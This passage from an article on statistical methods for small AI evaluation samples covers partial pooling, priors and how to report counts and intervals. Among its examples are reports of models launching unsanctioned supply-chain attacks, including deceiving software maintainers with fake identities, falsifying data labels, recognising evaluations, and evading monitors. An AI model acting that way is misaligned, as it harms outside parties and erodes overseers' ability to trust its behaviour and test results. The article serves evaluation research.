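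For partial pooling, the regression treats the scenario terms as draws from a bell curve with mean zero and estimates its width from the data. It can treat the interactions the same way, with a separate width. Statisticians call these terms random effects, and call freely estimated terms fixed effects. A regression with both is a *generalized linear mixed model*.

Without the interaction, a regression assumes that the odds ratio between two models is the same in every scenario. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) tests interactions between model and task to see whether some tasks affect certain models disproportionately. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares models on questions about research papers, with a fixed effect for each model and each question and a random effect for each paper. It found no strong evidence that four models differed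 from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Because its regression has no interaction, that conclusion concerns the models' general level and could miss opposite differences on particular questions.

Small cells often rule out a freely estimated interaction between model and scenario. In the invented table from the first section, Model A had 6 of 12 in scenario X and 0 of 3 in Y, and Model B had 2 of 3 and 2 of 12. With fixed effects for the scenarios and no interaction, the regression estimates Model A's rate in Y as 6% instead of 0%. It also gives an odds ratio of 2.8 for Model B relative to Model A, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.25 to 32, so either model could have the higher rate. Adding a freely estimated interaction would give the regression as many terms as there are cells, so it would reproduce the raw rates. It would then have no finite estimate for Model A in Y, because the log-odds of 0%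 are minus infinity.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) keeps the interaction whenever the fitting procedure converges, and otherwise reports the simpler regression and tests the interaction separately. This rule is practical, but a failure to converge often means there is too little data, and it is not evidence that the interaction is zero.

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework published by the UK AI Security Institute, provides software for hierarchical Bayesian regressions, with three worked examples. The paper recommends the software especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where conventional *t* tests become unreliable.

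In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. A hierarchical regression estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Adding up the counts would give an overall accuracy of about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The regression put overall performance midway between the results for the two subjects.

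Luettgau and colleagues argue that conventional error bars are too narrow here, but they compare 95% intervals with bars of one standard error, which are only about 68% intervals. A normal 95% interval for the coding result would run from 44% to 50%, almost the same as theirs. They also object that a paired *t* test needs groups of equal size, but coding and reasoning questions have no natural pairs, and an unpaired test doesn't need equal groups.

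Another example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. Both the *t* tests and the hierarchical regression showed GPT-4o ahead on two of them, DS-1000 and BoolQ. Partial pooling made little difference, as expected with groups this large.

The remaining example is closer to agent evaluations. Four models attempted each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test for AI assistants, ten times. Two of the models ran at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 11,650 observations. On most tasks, a model either always passed or always failed. An ordinary binomial regression assumes that all attempts with the same predictors are equally likely to pass. A beta-binomial regression, which lets that probability vary around the predicted value, fitted the results better. More reasoning effort improved o3-mini's results at every difficulty level, and o1's on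 all but the hard tasks.

These examples show that the framework can handle nested data, unequal groups and several factors at once. We can't tell from them how accurate it is with two or three episodes per cell, because their smallest groups have about ten and nobody knows the true rates.

The clustered simulations by Bowyer and colleagues are a better test because the true rates were known. The Bayesian method that modelled the clusters was the only one they tried whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. The test favoured this method because the simulated rates came from the distributions it assumed. When they changed those distributions in further tests, Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the normal approximation.

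*HiBayES* treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe for small cells because the fewer episodes a model has, the wider its interval and the more easily the other model's interval fits inside it. With a uniform prior, the interval for Model A's 0 of 3 in scenario Y is 0% to 53%, and the interval for Model B's 2 of 12 is about 3% to 42%. The two models would count as equivalent, although the data also fit a difference of 30 points in either direction.

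### NIST's results with mixed models

Keller and colleagues tested mixed models on simulated data and on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They found that a well-specified mixed model gave correct estimates of generalized accuracy (accuracy on all similar questions). The estimates were close to simple averages but had narrower intervals.

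On GPQA-Diamond, simple averages gave the widest intervals for generalized accuracy. Averaging over repeated attempts at each question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. NIST notes that the mixed model's narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

A mixed model also separates variation between repeats of the same question from variation between questions, which an average does not show. The models scored about 83% on both a BIG-Bench Hard task about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, but results on the table task varied less between repeats and more between questions. Extra repeats would therefore be more useful for the fallacies task, and extra questions for the table task.

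Estimates of question difficulty can also reveal problems with a benchmark. The GPQA-Diamond questions that were hard for the models had little relation to those the question writers had labelled as hard. People and language models may struggle with different questions, or the labels may be poor.

These benchmarks each have about 200 questions or more, enough to estimate the spread between questions fairly well. A safety test with four scenarios gives far less information about that spread, so the same gain in precision would depend mostly on the assumptions.

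NIST asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating, to adopt an explicit statistical model, and to disclose the assumptions behind it. For the logistic regression above, evaluators would disclose the assumptions that the scenarios represent the population named in the claim, that scenario effects follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, and that episodes within a cell are independent. If the regression has no interaction, they should also state that they assume the same odds ratio everywhere.

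### A biology trial with nine events

A randomized trial shows what partial pooling can add when an outcome is rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people with little laboratory experience do practical work. The trial randomly assigned 153 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that model parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

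The preregistered primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The counts for individual tasks below follow from the published differences and ratios.

| Outcome | With language models (77) | Internet only (76) | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
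|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Micropipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

One more success in the language-model group would have made the two primary rates almost equal. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without, but the trial had far fewer successes. They estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at the baseline rate they observed.

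After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian regression to all five tasks. It partially pooled the effect of language models across tasks and included a random effect for each participant's skill, since the same people attempted several tasks. The estimated ratio for the primary endpoint was 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For an untested "typical" task of this kind, the ratio was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of being above 1.

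The ratio for the primary endpoint was 0.79 as observed and 1.32 as modelled, so partial pooling reversed its direction. Nine events provide little information about the ratio, so the modelled estimate depends mainly on the individual tasks, four of which favoured language models. The reversal isn't an error, but readers should not treat 1.32 as a second measurement of the primary endpoint that replaces the first.

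Adding up the counts would have given a different answer, a ratio of 1.15, from 150 successes in 385 attempts with language models and 129 in 380 without, counting each participant once per task. Most of those successes were in micropipetting and cell culture, where so many people succeeded without language models that the ratio could not be very high. The hierarchical regression keeps these successes from dominating the estimate for a typical task.

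In the combined analysis, the interval for a typical task ends at 2.62, so a fivefold benefit would be hard to reconcile with the data and the statistical model. However, the interval also includes no benefit and a modest disadvantage. The trial tested AI models from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence about those from late 2026.

Predictive accuracy gave little reason to choose partial pooling over separate effects for each task. Hong and colleagues scored each regression on how well it predicted results left out of the fitting. The score was −309.0 with partial pooling across tasks and −310.8 without it, where closer to zero is better. Including participants' skill changed the score much more, by over 50 points. The overall estimate was similar in all four regressions, but the estimates for individual tasks varied.

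The regression also can't separate tasks that the trial's design linked. Participants could attempt virus production only after keeping cells alive, so any help with cell culture would also have raised the number who could attempt it. If only the participants who completed the cell culture task had that opportunity, their success rates were 14 of 53 and 9 of 42, a ratio of 1.23 instead of 1.54. That ratio is also flawed, because it compares people who passed an earlier task rather than the groups formed at random. The researchers acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of language models on individual tasks from such prerequisites.

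They also recorded how many steps of each task each participant completed, which gave them more information per person. A regression on these steps gave probabilities of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that language models helped people get further. When successes are rare, measuring partial progress is often better than borrowing information from other tasks, because it adds observations. But progress is a different outcome from success, since someone can get further and still fail.

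### How much the prior decides

Critics of Bayesian methods object that the prior is subjective and can determine the answer. They are right that it can determine the answer when cells are small. The following priors all have a mean of 20% but differ in how strongly they pull the groups' rates together.

| Prior | Equivalent number of earlier episodes | Estimate for 2 of 3 | Estimate for 0 of 3 |
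|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.2, 0.8) | 1 | 55% | 5% |
| Beta(2, 8) | 10 | 31% | 15% |
| Beta(20, 80) | 100 | 21% | 19% |

Published analyses differ by almost this much. The clustered method of Bowyer and colleagues uses a prior for *a* + *b* with an average of 1, which corresponds to the first row. In the first two *HiBayES* examples, the prior for the spread between subjects or benchmarks puts 95% of its probability on a standard deviation below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. At that spread, with an average rate of 20%, a result of 2 of 3 would be adjusted to about 21%. This prior did little harm in those examples because each group had hundreds or thousands of questions, but with three episodes it would amount to complete pooling.

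Luettgau and colleagues reply that a Bayesian analysis states its assumptions openly, so other researchers can criticise them. They also recommend simulating results from the prior before fitting, to check that it doesn't imply anything absurd. Bowyer and colleagues prefer broad priors that favour no particular level of performance. These are good answers to the objection that priors are hidden or arbitrary, but an openly stated prior can still be wrong. If a conclusion holds under one reasonable prior and fails under another, the episodes alone don't establish it.

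Estimating the prior from the groups helps only when there are many groups. Even the 20 invented scenarios are too few to estimate it well. If one event moved from a scenario with two to a scenario with none, the counts would vary slightly less than chance predicts. The simple calculation would then estimate no spread, and the estimate for 2 of 3 would become 20%. If one event instead moved between two scenarios that had one each, *a* + *b* would fall from 10 to 4, and the estimate for 2 of 3 would become 40%.

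Three or four groups give an even less precise estimate of how much rates vary between scenarios. Suppose evaluators knew the exact true rates in four scenarios, and such rates followed a bell curve. The 95% interval for the standard deviation across all similar scenarios would still run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed value. With three scenarios, it would run from 0.52 to 6.3 times.

A full Bayesian analysis accounts for this uncertainty by averaging over many possible spreads, which widens its intervals. But with so few groups, the amount of widening depends largely on the prior for the spread. Evaluators with four scenarios could instead use a fixed prior based on earlier tests of the same kind, or show the estimates for several spreads.

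### When one scenario really is dangerous

Moving small cells' rates towards the average can hide a dangerous scenario. If a model always takes an unsanctioned action in one scenario, three episodes will give 3 of 3, but a Beta(2, 8) prior will lower the estimated rate from 100% to 38%.

The usual reply is that extreme results in small groups are often luck. If all 20 invented scenarios had a true rate of 20%, we would expect about two of them to show at least 2 of 3 by chance. Taking the highest observed rates at face value would therefore overestimate the true rates in those scenarios. Partial pooling reduces this error on average across the scenarios.

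That reply depends on the shape of the prior. The GAIA results suggest that agents often succeed almost always or almost never. Suppose the same is true of unsanctioned actions, and that five out of every six scenarios have a rate of 5% and the rest have a rate of 95%. The average is again 20%. A scenario with 2 of 3 then has a 79% chance of being one with the 95% rate, and its estimated rate is 76%, higher than the observed 67%. Beta(2, 8) has the same average but gives an estimate of 31%, because it assumes that most rates cluster around a single value.

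Even with a suitable prior, minimizing average error is the wrong goal if missing one dangerous scenario is much worse than investigating several harmless ones. A partially pooled estimate is useful for predicting a typical result, but evaluators shouldn't use it to conclude that a scenario is safe. They should read the transcripts behind the 2 of 3 result and run that scenario again, whatever the regression estimates. The new episodes will reduce the influence of the prior.

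### When to refuse to combine

Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, evaluators have no reason to expect a higher rate in one group than in another. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*. Evaluators can still combine groups with a known difference in one regression if they include a term for that difference, such as whether the agent had an administrator's account. Estimating that term requires several scenarios of each kind. With only one of each, the regression can't separate the effect of the account from everything else that differs between the two scenarios.

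A regression can't create a shared denominator. Entering the 83% from Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5 and the 21% from AISI's whole episodes as two groups would produce an estimate between them, but that estimate would describe neither replays nor whole episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions out of 19 can't be included at all, because the 19 aren't opportunities to act.

Scoring errors that differ between scenarios cause a similar problem. If the scorer raises more false alarms in one scenario, the regression counts the extra events as real and moves the estimates for the other scenarios towards that scenario's inflated result. One unsuitable group can therefore distort every estimate, whereas in a table of separate results it would affect only its own row.

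Evaluators should not combine groups that fail any of the five checks in a way that matters to the claim, unless they have enough data to model the difference. They should also keep groups separate when the decision concerns one scenario and the combined estimate would depend mostly on data from the others. If there are only a few groups and reasonable priors lead to different decisions, combining the groups will not settle which decision to make.

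The invented table with Models A and B fits that last description. Two scenarios are too few to estimate how much scenarios of this kind differ, so any partially pooled estimate would depend mainly on the analyst's choice of prior. The four cells should stay separate until the evaluators have run more episodes in the two cells with three episodes each, and more scenarios if the claim extends beyond X and Y.

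## How do small-sample results mislead readers, and how should they be reported?

Evaluators who keep small cells separate still have to publish them, and many readers will see only a percentage in a chart or a news story. Readers can be misled if they don't know the count behind a percentage, take a result of zero to mean that something never happens, see one striking result without the ordinary ones around it, or read a retelling that leaves out the denominator.

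### Percentages without counts

A spreadsheet will display 66.7% whether a model takes an unsanctioned action in 2 of 3 episodes or in 667 of 1,000. The 95% Wilson interval is 21% to 94% for the first result and 64% to 70% for the second. The decimal place makes the figure more misleading, because it suggests a measurement precise enough to tell 66.7% from 66.6%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the counts behind one comparison of two models. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task and checked whether they falsified data labels. GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100 (36%). The second rate is based on a hundredth as many runs, but readers can use the counts to calculate confidence intervals of 0.11% to 0.27% and 27% to 46%, which are so far apart that the difference in sample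 size hardly matters. These intervals account only for chance, however. All the runs used one simulated task, and Apollo doesn't regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra's alignment, partly because the model often stated in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.

The same document shows how two cases can produce most of a gap in a chart. OpenAI measured how well a monitoring model detects certain behaviour from an agent's actions alone. In one test the monitor did better on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it missed two of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases. OpenAI read those two transcripts and concluded that the difference did not reflect a meaningful improvement.

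### Zero and "every time"

Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. For example, three episodes without an event are compatible with a true rate of up to 63%.

The opposite error is to read "succeeded in every run" as "always succeeds". In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the test in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a high success rate, but by the same exact method the true rate could be as low as 78%. A setup error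 also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and more runs with that extra access wouldn't show how often the models would succeed without it.

Mathur adds that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did not complete the test in any attempt, but does not say how many attempts it had. Its true success rate could be as high as 63% if it had three attempts, but only as high as 22% if it had 12.

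### A striking cell picked from many

Suppose evaluators run one model through three episodes in each of 20 scenarios, and its true rate of unsanctioned actions is 20% in all of them. The chance that a given scenario shows the action at least twice is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.104)²⁰ = 89%.

Evaluators who look for the worst scenario will therefore nearly always find one with an observed rate of at least 67%, even though no scenario is actually worse than any other. If they report only that scenario, they will mislead readers although every number in the report is correct.

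The simplest statistical fix is the *Bonferroni correction*, which multiplies a p-value by the number of cells examined. If the true rate is 20%, the probability of getting 3 of 3 is 0.8%, which looks impressive for a single scenario chosen in advance. Correcting for 20 cells raises it to 16%, so no result from three episodes could pass the usual 5% threshold here. With five episodes in each scenario, 5 of 5 would pass, at 0.6% after correction.

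Evaluators can also rerun the striking scenario and estimate its rate from the new episodes only. If the true rate is 20%, the new results will average 20%, because nobody selected them for being high. AISI took a related approach after its July incident. It built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common such attacks are, instead of estimating a rate from the case that had attracted attention (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

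Headlines often report the best result from a small sample. The figure in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* comes from the fastest of the 12 Zero Energy runs. The median run took about 15 hours, as the article reports further down. The fastest of 12 runs falls, on average, at about the 8th percentile of all the times the model might take, so a thirteenth run would probably be much slower.

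### Denominators lost in retelling

A news report can omit a denominator even when the original researchers stated it. In September 2026, AISI published the results of a simulated test of whether OpenAI's models carry out unauthorised attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and "none" for GPT-5.5. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) state in the paper behind the story, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, that GPT-5.5 ran on a smaller subset of the scenarios, though they expect its results to be indicative. Someone who read only the news story would assume that all three models took the same test.

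The meaning of "none" depends on the missing episode count. If GPT-5.5 had 250 independent episodes, the upper bound on its rate is 1.2%, well below GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3%. If it had 50, the bound is 5.8%, not far below GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. Repeated episodes of the same scenarios would weaken either bound.

Secondary accounts sometimes repeat two correct numbers that give a misleading rate when divided. Willison quotes AISI's figures of 122 attempts and 19 unsanctioned actions in the July incident. A reader who divides 19 by 122 gets 16%, nearly twice the share of episodes that contained such an action.

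Journalists can also include the counts in their stories. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says the two newer models solved Zero Energy "in every completed run", while Mathur gives 12 of 12 and 11 of 11 and mentions the run that was cut short. Both descriptions are accurate, but readers need Mathur's counts to calculate an interval for the success rate.

### Why readers trust small samples

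Statistical training doesn't reliably protect people from these mistakes. For *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman surveyed people at two professional meetings, one of mathematical psychologists and one of the American Psychological Association. In one question, they described an experiment on 20 people with a significant result (*z* = 2.23, where the usual threshold is 1.96) and asked how likely the result of a second experiment, on ten more people, was to be significant by a one-tailed test. The median answer was 85%. Tversky and Kahneman considered 48% a much more reasonable estimate, and only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%.

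Their figure follows from the size of the second sample. Even if the true effect equals the observed one, halving the sample divides the expected *z* by √2, which gives 1.58. The one-tailed threshold is 1.64, so the repeat would succeed slightly less than half the time.

Another question described a student who had analysed many variables in 40 animals and found one striking result. Most respondents wanted the student to repeat the study, with a median recommendation of 20 animals. Tversky and Kahneman then asked what the student should do if the repeat gave a weaker, non-significant result in the same direction. The most popular of four options was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups. But chance would often produce such a difference, so it may have needed no other explanation.

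In a problem from their later work, one hospital has about 45 births a day and another about 15. Each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies are boys. The smaller hospital should have about twice as many such days (roughly 15% of days compared with 7%), because small samples vary more. When 95 students were asked which hospital would record more of these days, 53 said the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals.

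Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1997 that the hospital problem understates how well people reason about sample size. People do much better when asked which of two samples is likely to give the more accurate average than when they have to imagine how results would vary over many samples. Readers who can see that one rate comes from three episodes and another from 300 may therefore well know which to trust.

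Counts alone can mislead too. In experiments by Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein (1994), people could win money by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. One had one red bean among 10, and the other had, for example, seven among 100. Many chose the second bowl despite its lower chance of winning, and some said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated cancer as riskier when told that it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told that it killed 24.14 out of 100, even though the second rate is nearly twice as high.

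None of these experiments tested people reading AI evaluations, but they suggest that readers need both counts and percentages. Readers who see "17 of 10,000" next to "36 of 100" may compare 17 with 36. Percentages prevent that mistake, but without counts they hide the sample sizes, so readers may give a result from a sample of 100 as much weight as one from a sample of 10,000.

### Three of ten, then six of ten

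Readers of AI evaluations expect newer models to do better, so they are strongly tempted to explain a difference that chance could have produced. "The Last Ones" is an AISI simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model was a step up from earlier ones. It was the first to solve The Last Ones from start to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had solved it in 6 of 10.

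The success rate doubled from 3 of 10 at the older checkpoint to 6 of 10 at the newer one, but the 95% Wilson intervals overlap widely, at 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37, so a difference this large would not be unusual if the two checkpoints were equally capable. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes in 10 attempts to reach significance, since 8 gives a p-value of 0.07.

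This doesn't show that the checkpoints were equally good, because the data are consistent with anything from a modest decline to an improvement of about 60 percentage points. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the planning formula given earlier gives about 40 attempts per checkpoint, four times as many as AISI ran. Each attempt takes a long time and many tokens, so ten was a reasonable number for finding out whether a model could finish the range at all.

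AISI had more evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint solved a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* notes that the earlier Mythos version had not solved it. If the earlier version also made ten attempts at Cooling Tower and failed them all, an exact test that compares the checkpoints within each simulation and combines the evidence would give a p-value of about 0.07. That is considerably stronger evidence than the result from The Last Ones alone, but it is still not conclusive.

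"Clear all" in The Decoder's headline is true if the model finished each simulation at least once, and 3 of 10 is ample proof of that. But the headline gives no success rate, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the model reliably defeats both simulations.

### How many episodes are behind 29.2% and 6.3%?

Readers sometimes have to work out a denominator themselves. The AISI test behind the GPT-6 Astra figures gave models simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target, all earlier attempts had failed, and the agent appeared to have internet access by accident. Souly and colleagues recorded whether the agent then attacked outsiders, for example by creating a fake identity to deceive the maintainers of a public software project. The headline rates count episodes in which the agent tried to get malicious code into such a project, which was the most severe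 stage.

A rounded percentage limits which counts could have produced it. A figure of 29.2% means the unrounded rate lies between 29.15% and 29.25%. For each possible number of episodes, a reader can check whether any whole number of events gives a rate in that range.

| Reported rate | Numbers of episodes up to 100 that fit |
|---|---|
| 29.2% | 24, 48, 65, 72, 89, 96 |
| 6.3% | 16, 32, 48, 63, 64, 79, 80, 95, 96 |

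Only 48 and 96 appear in both rows. With 48 episodes per model, the counts would be 14 and 3. This assumes that 3/48, which is exactly 6.25%, was rounded up, though some software rounds it down to 6.2%. A reader with only the news story might conclude that AISI had run 48 episodes of each model.

That conclusion would be wrong. Souly and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, for up to 500 episodes per model. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 29.2% is exactly 146 of 500. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 6.3% doesn't match any count out of 500, because 31 gives 6.2% and 32 gives 6.4%. The nearest fit is 31 events in 489 to 496 episodes, so a few of that model's episodes were probably missing or invalid. If the main result covers only the 90 scenarios that the researchers set aside to measure the full range, 442, 445 or 448 episodes would fit both rates. These exact counts are inferred from the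 rounded rates, but the design the researchers describe implies several hundred episodes per model.

With 48 episodes, the interval for GPT-6 Astra would be 18% to 43%. With 500 independent episodes, it would be 25% to 33%, but the episodes come in groups of five from the same scenario. At an intraclass correlation of 0.5, which is realistic for agents, the interval for scenarios of this kind would be about 22% to 36%. Even then, the 23-point gap between the two models would be more than five standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

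The 29.2% rate is not an estimate for ordinary cybersecurity work, because AISI had a language model write the scenarios and told it what kinds of situations were likely to produce the behaviour. The developers' safeguards were also off. Some episodes ran out of budget while the agent was still trying to create an account, so Souly and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds for this test. They also think GPT-6 Astra's greater tendency to notice signs of a simulation may explain part of the increase over earlier models.

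Several other rates exist for the same model and much the same behaviour.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Standard instructions | Scope spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the simulation | 60 of 499 (12.0%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Later version, main result | 29.2% | |
| Later version, ten selected scenarios | 26 of 50 (52%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |

OpenAI published the first row on 3 September, and AISI published the other two later that month. In between, AISI had made the simulation more realistic. Someone who saw 12% in one document and 29% in the other might mistake this change in the test for a decline in the model. The last row covers the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. Both columns use the same scenarios, so the row is useful for measuring the effect of clearer instructions, but "52%" would be badly misleading as a general rate.

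### What to put in a report

Most of these misreadings occur because a number appears without the information needed to interpret it. A report should therefore give the following for every rate that a conclusion depends on.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Counts | Events and denominator beside the percentage, as in "2 of 3 (67%)" |
| Unit | Whether the count is of episodes, actions, questions or models |
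| Eligibility rule | Which episodes could have contained the event and been recorded |
| Exclusions | How many episodes were removed from each group, and why |
| Episodes per scenario | The number for each model, including scenarios with none |
| Interval | The range, its level and the method used |
| Cells examined | Every combination that the evaluators looked at, including uneventful ones |
| Weights | How much each group contributes to a pooled figure |

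A misleading sentence about the invented Models A and B might read: "Model A misbehaved in 40.0% of tests, compared with 26.7% for Model B, though it never did so in scenario Y." All the arithmetic is right. The rewritten version is longer:

> Models A and B each completed 15 episodes across two scenarios, and no episodes were excluded. In scenario X, Model A took at least one unsanctioned action in 6 of 12 episodes (50%, 95% Wilson interval 25% to 75%) and Model B did so in 2 of 3 (67%, 21% to 94%). In scenario Y, Model A did so in 0 of 3 episodes (0%, 0% to 56%) and Model B in 2 of 12 (17%, 5% to 45%). These four cells are the only ones examined. Weighting the scenarios equally gives 25% for Model A and 42% for Model B, but the data do not establish which model takes such actions more often (p = 0.62).

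In a summary, evaluators could write that 15 episodes of each model were too few to tell which one misbehaves more. This sentence is short and includes the denominator, so a journalist can copy it word for word without misleading anyone. Putting the count in the same sentence as the rate matters more than putting it in a footnote, because people who retell a result usually copy the sentence without the footnote.

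### Existing rules

Existing guidance on reporting relies mostly on disclosure and judgement. NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US standards institute issued in January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. It recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, share how they ran a test and qualify the claims they base on it. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies to the reports that developers publish with new models and initially focuses on chemical and biological tests. Reports that follow it should give the number of test items, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, among other things. Outsiders can also use it as a checklist to see what a developer has left out.

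Both would have prevented some of the problems above. For instance, a report that followed STREAM would give GPT-5.5's sample size. Neither is meant to set a minimum group size for reporting a percentage.

Since 2017, the US National Center for Health Statistics has used numerical rules to decide whether to publish a proportion. It withholds a proportion if the sample has fewer than 30 people or the 95% confidence interval is at least 30 percentage points wide. It publishes proportions whose interval is no wider than 5 points. For widths between 5 and 30 points, it withholds the proportion if the interval is wider than 130% of the proportion. A statistician reviews any proportion based on zero events. The rules use Clopper-Pearson intervals, adjusted for the way surveys select people.

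These rules would remove most small-cell results from AI evaluation. Both 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 come from samples that are too small, since a rate near 50% needs almost 50 independent episodes before its interval is narrow enough. The results from AISI's July exercise illustrate an awkward side effect. Mythos 5's 9 of 43 would pass and be reported as 21%, because its interval is 26 points wide, or 124% of the rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's 1 of 35 would fail and be left blank, because the width of its interval is about five times the rate.

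OpenAI applies a much weaker rule in one part of its system card. For some monitoring tests, it considers a result unreliable and does not report it if there are fewer than three positive instances. A monitor's detection rate is the share of positive instances it catches, so this sets a minimum denominator of three. The rule excludes the worst cases but still allows rates based on three instances.

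### Suppress small cells or publish every count?

The argument for suppressing small-sample percentages is that readers ignore caveats or leave them out when they repeat a figure. Tversky and Kahneman's respondents were professionals who saw the sample sizes and still expected too much from small samples. Withholding a percentage keeps it out of headlines, and readers lose almost nothing if it came from three episodes, because it would have told them very little.

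Suppressing small-sample results does more harm in safety evaluation than in health statistics, because a health survey estimates how common something is, whereas a safety evaluator may be looking for an event that should never happen. If a model deletes files in 2 of 3 episodes of one scenario, a rule that replaced the result with a blank would hide it from everyone outside the organisation. Other researchers also need the counts from small cells so they can combine them with results from other scenarios, using stratified estimates or partial pooling.

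Suppressing some results can also bias those that remain if the rule depends on the number of events. Suppose that, of the 20 scenarios with a true rate of 20% and three episodes each, evaluators publish only those with at least two events because a single event might be a fluke. The published scenarios will have an average observed rate of 69%. A rule based on the number of episodes avoids this bias because evaluators can apply it before they see any outcome.

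The better policy is to publish every count but withhold percentages for very small cells. A table can show "2 of 3" with its interval, but without a percentage, a bar or a place in a ranking. Charts and summaries can leave out cells below a minimum size that the evaluators set in advance. This keeps the evidence available while giving readers fewer figures to misquote. Readers can still calculate the percentage themselves, but they will have seen the sample size.

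### Running more episodes where they are needed

Evaluators can also avoid some small cells by moving episodes from scenarios that have too many to those that have too few. Most tests run every scenario the same number of times, even after the results for some have become clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an open-source tool from AISI that determines during a test which items need more runs.

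After each batch of results, the software computes a Bayesian interval for each item and for each group, such as one model on one task. It stops testing an item or group when the interval is narrower than the evaluators' target width, such as 5 percentage points. If the target is out of reach, it can also stop once further results barely narrow the interval.

The interval shrinks quickly when no events occur, so a simple version of the rule would stop before a rare event had a fair chance to appear. To prevent this, optstop by default treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated rate is below 1%. In a simplified calculation that assumes independent episodes of one scenario and all rates equally likely beforehand, about 70 episodes without an event would meet a 5-point target at the tool's default level of 97%. With the fivefold adjustment, it would take about 350.

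Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 test items and ten runs per item. He ran each test to the end and compared the full result with the result at the point where optstop would have stopped. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two scores differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

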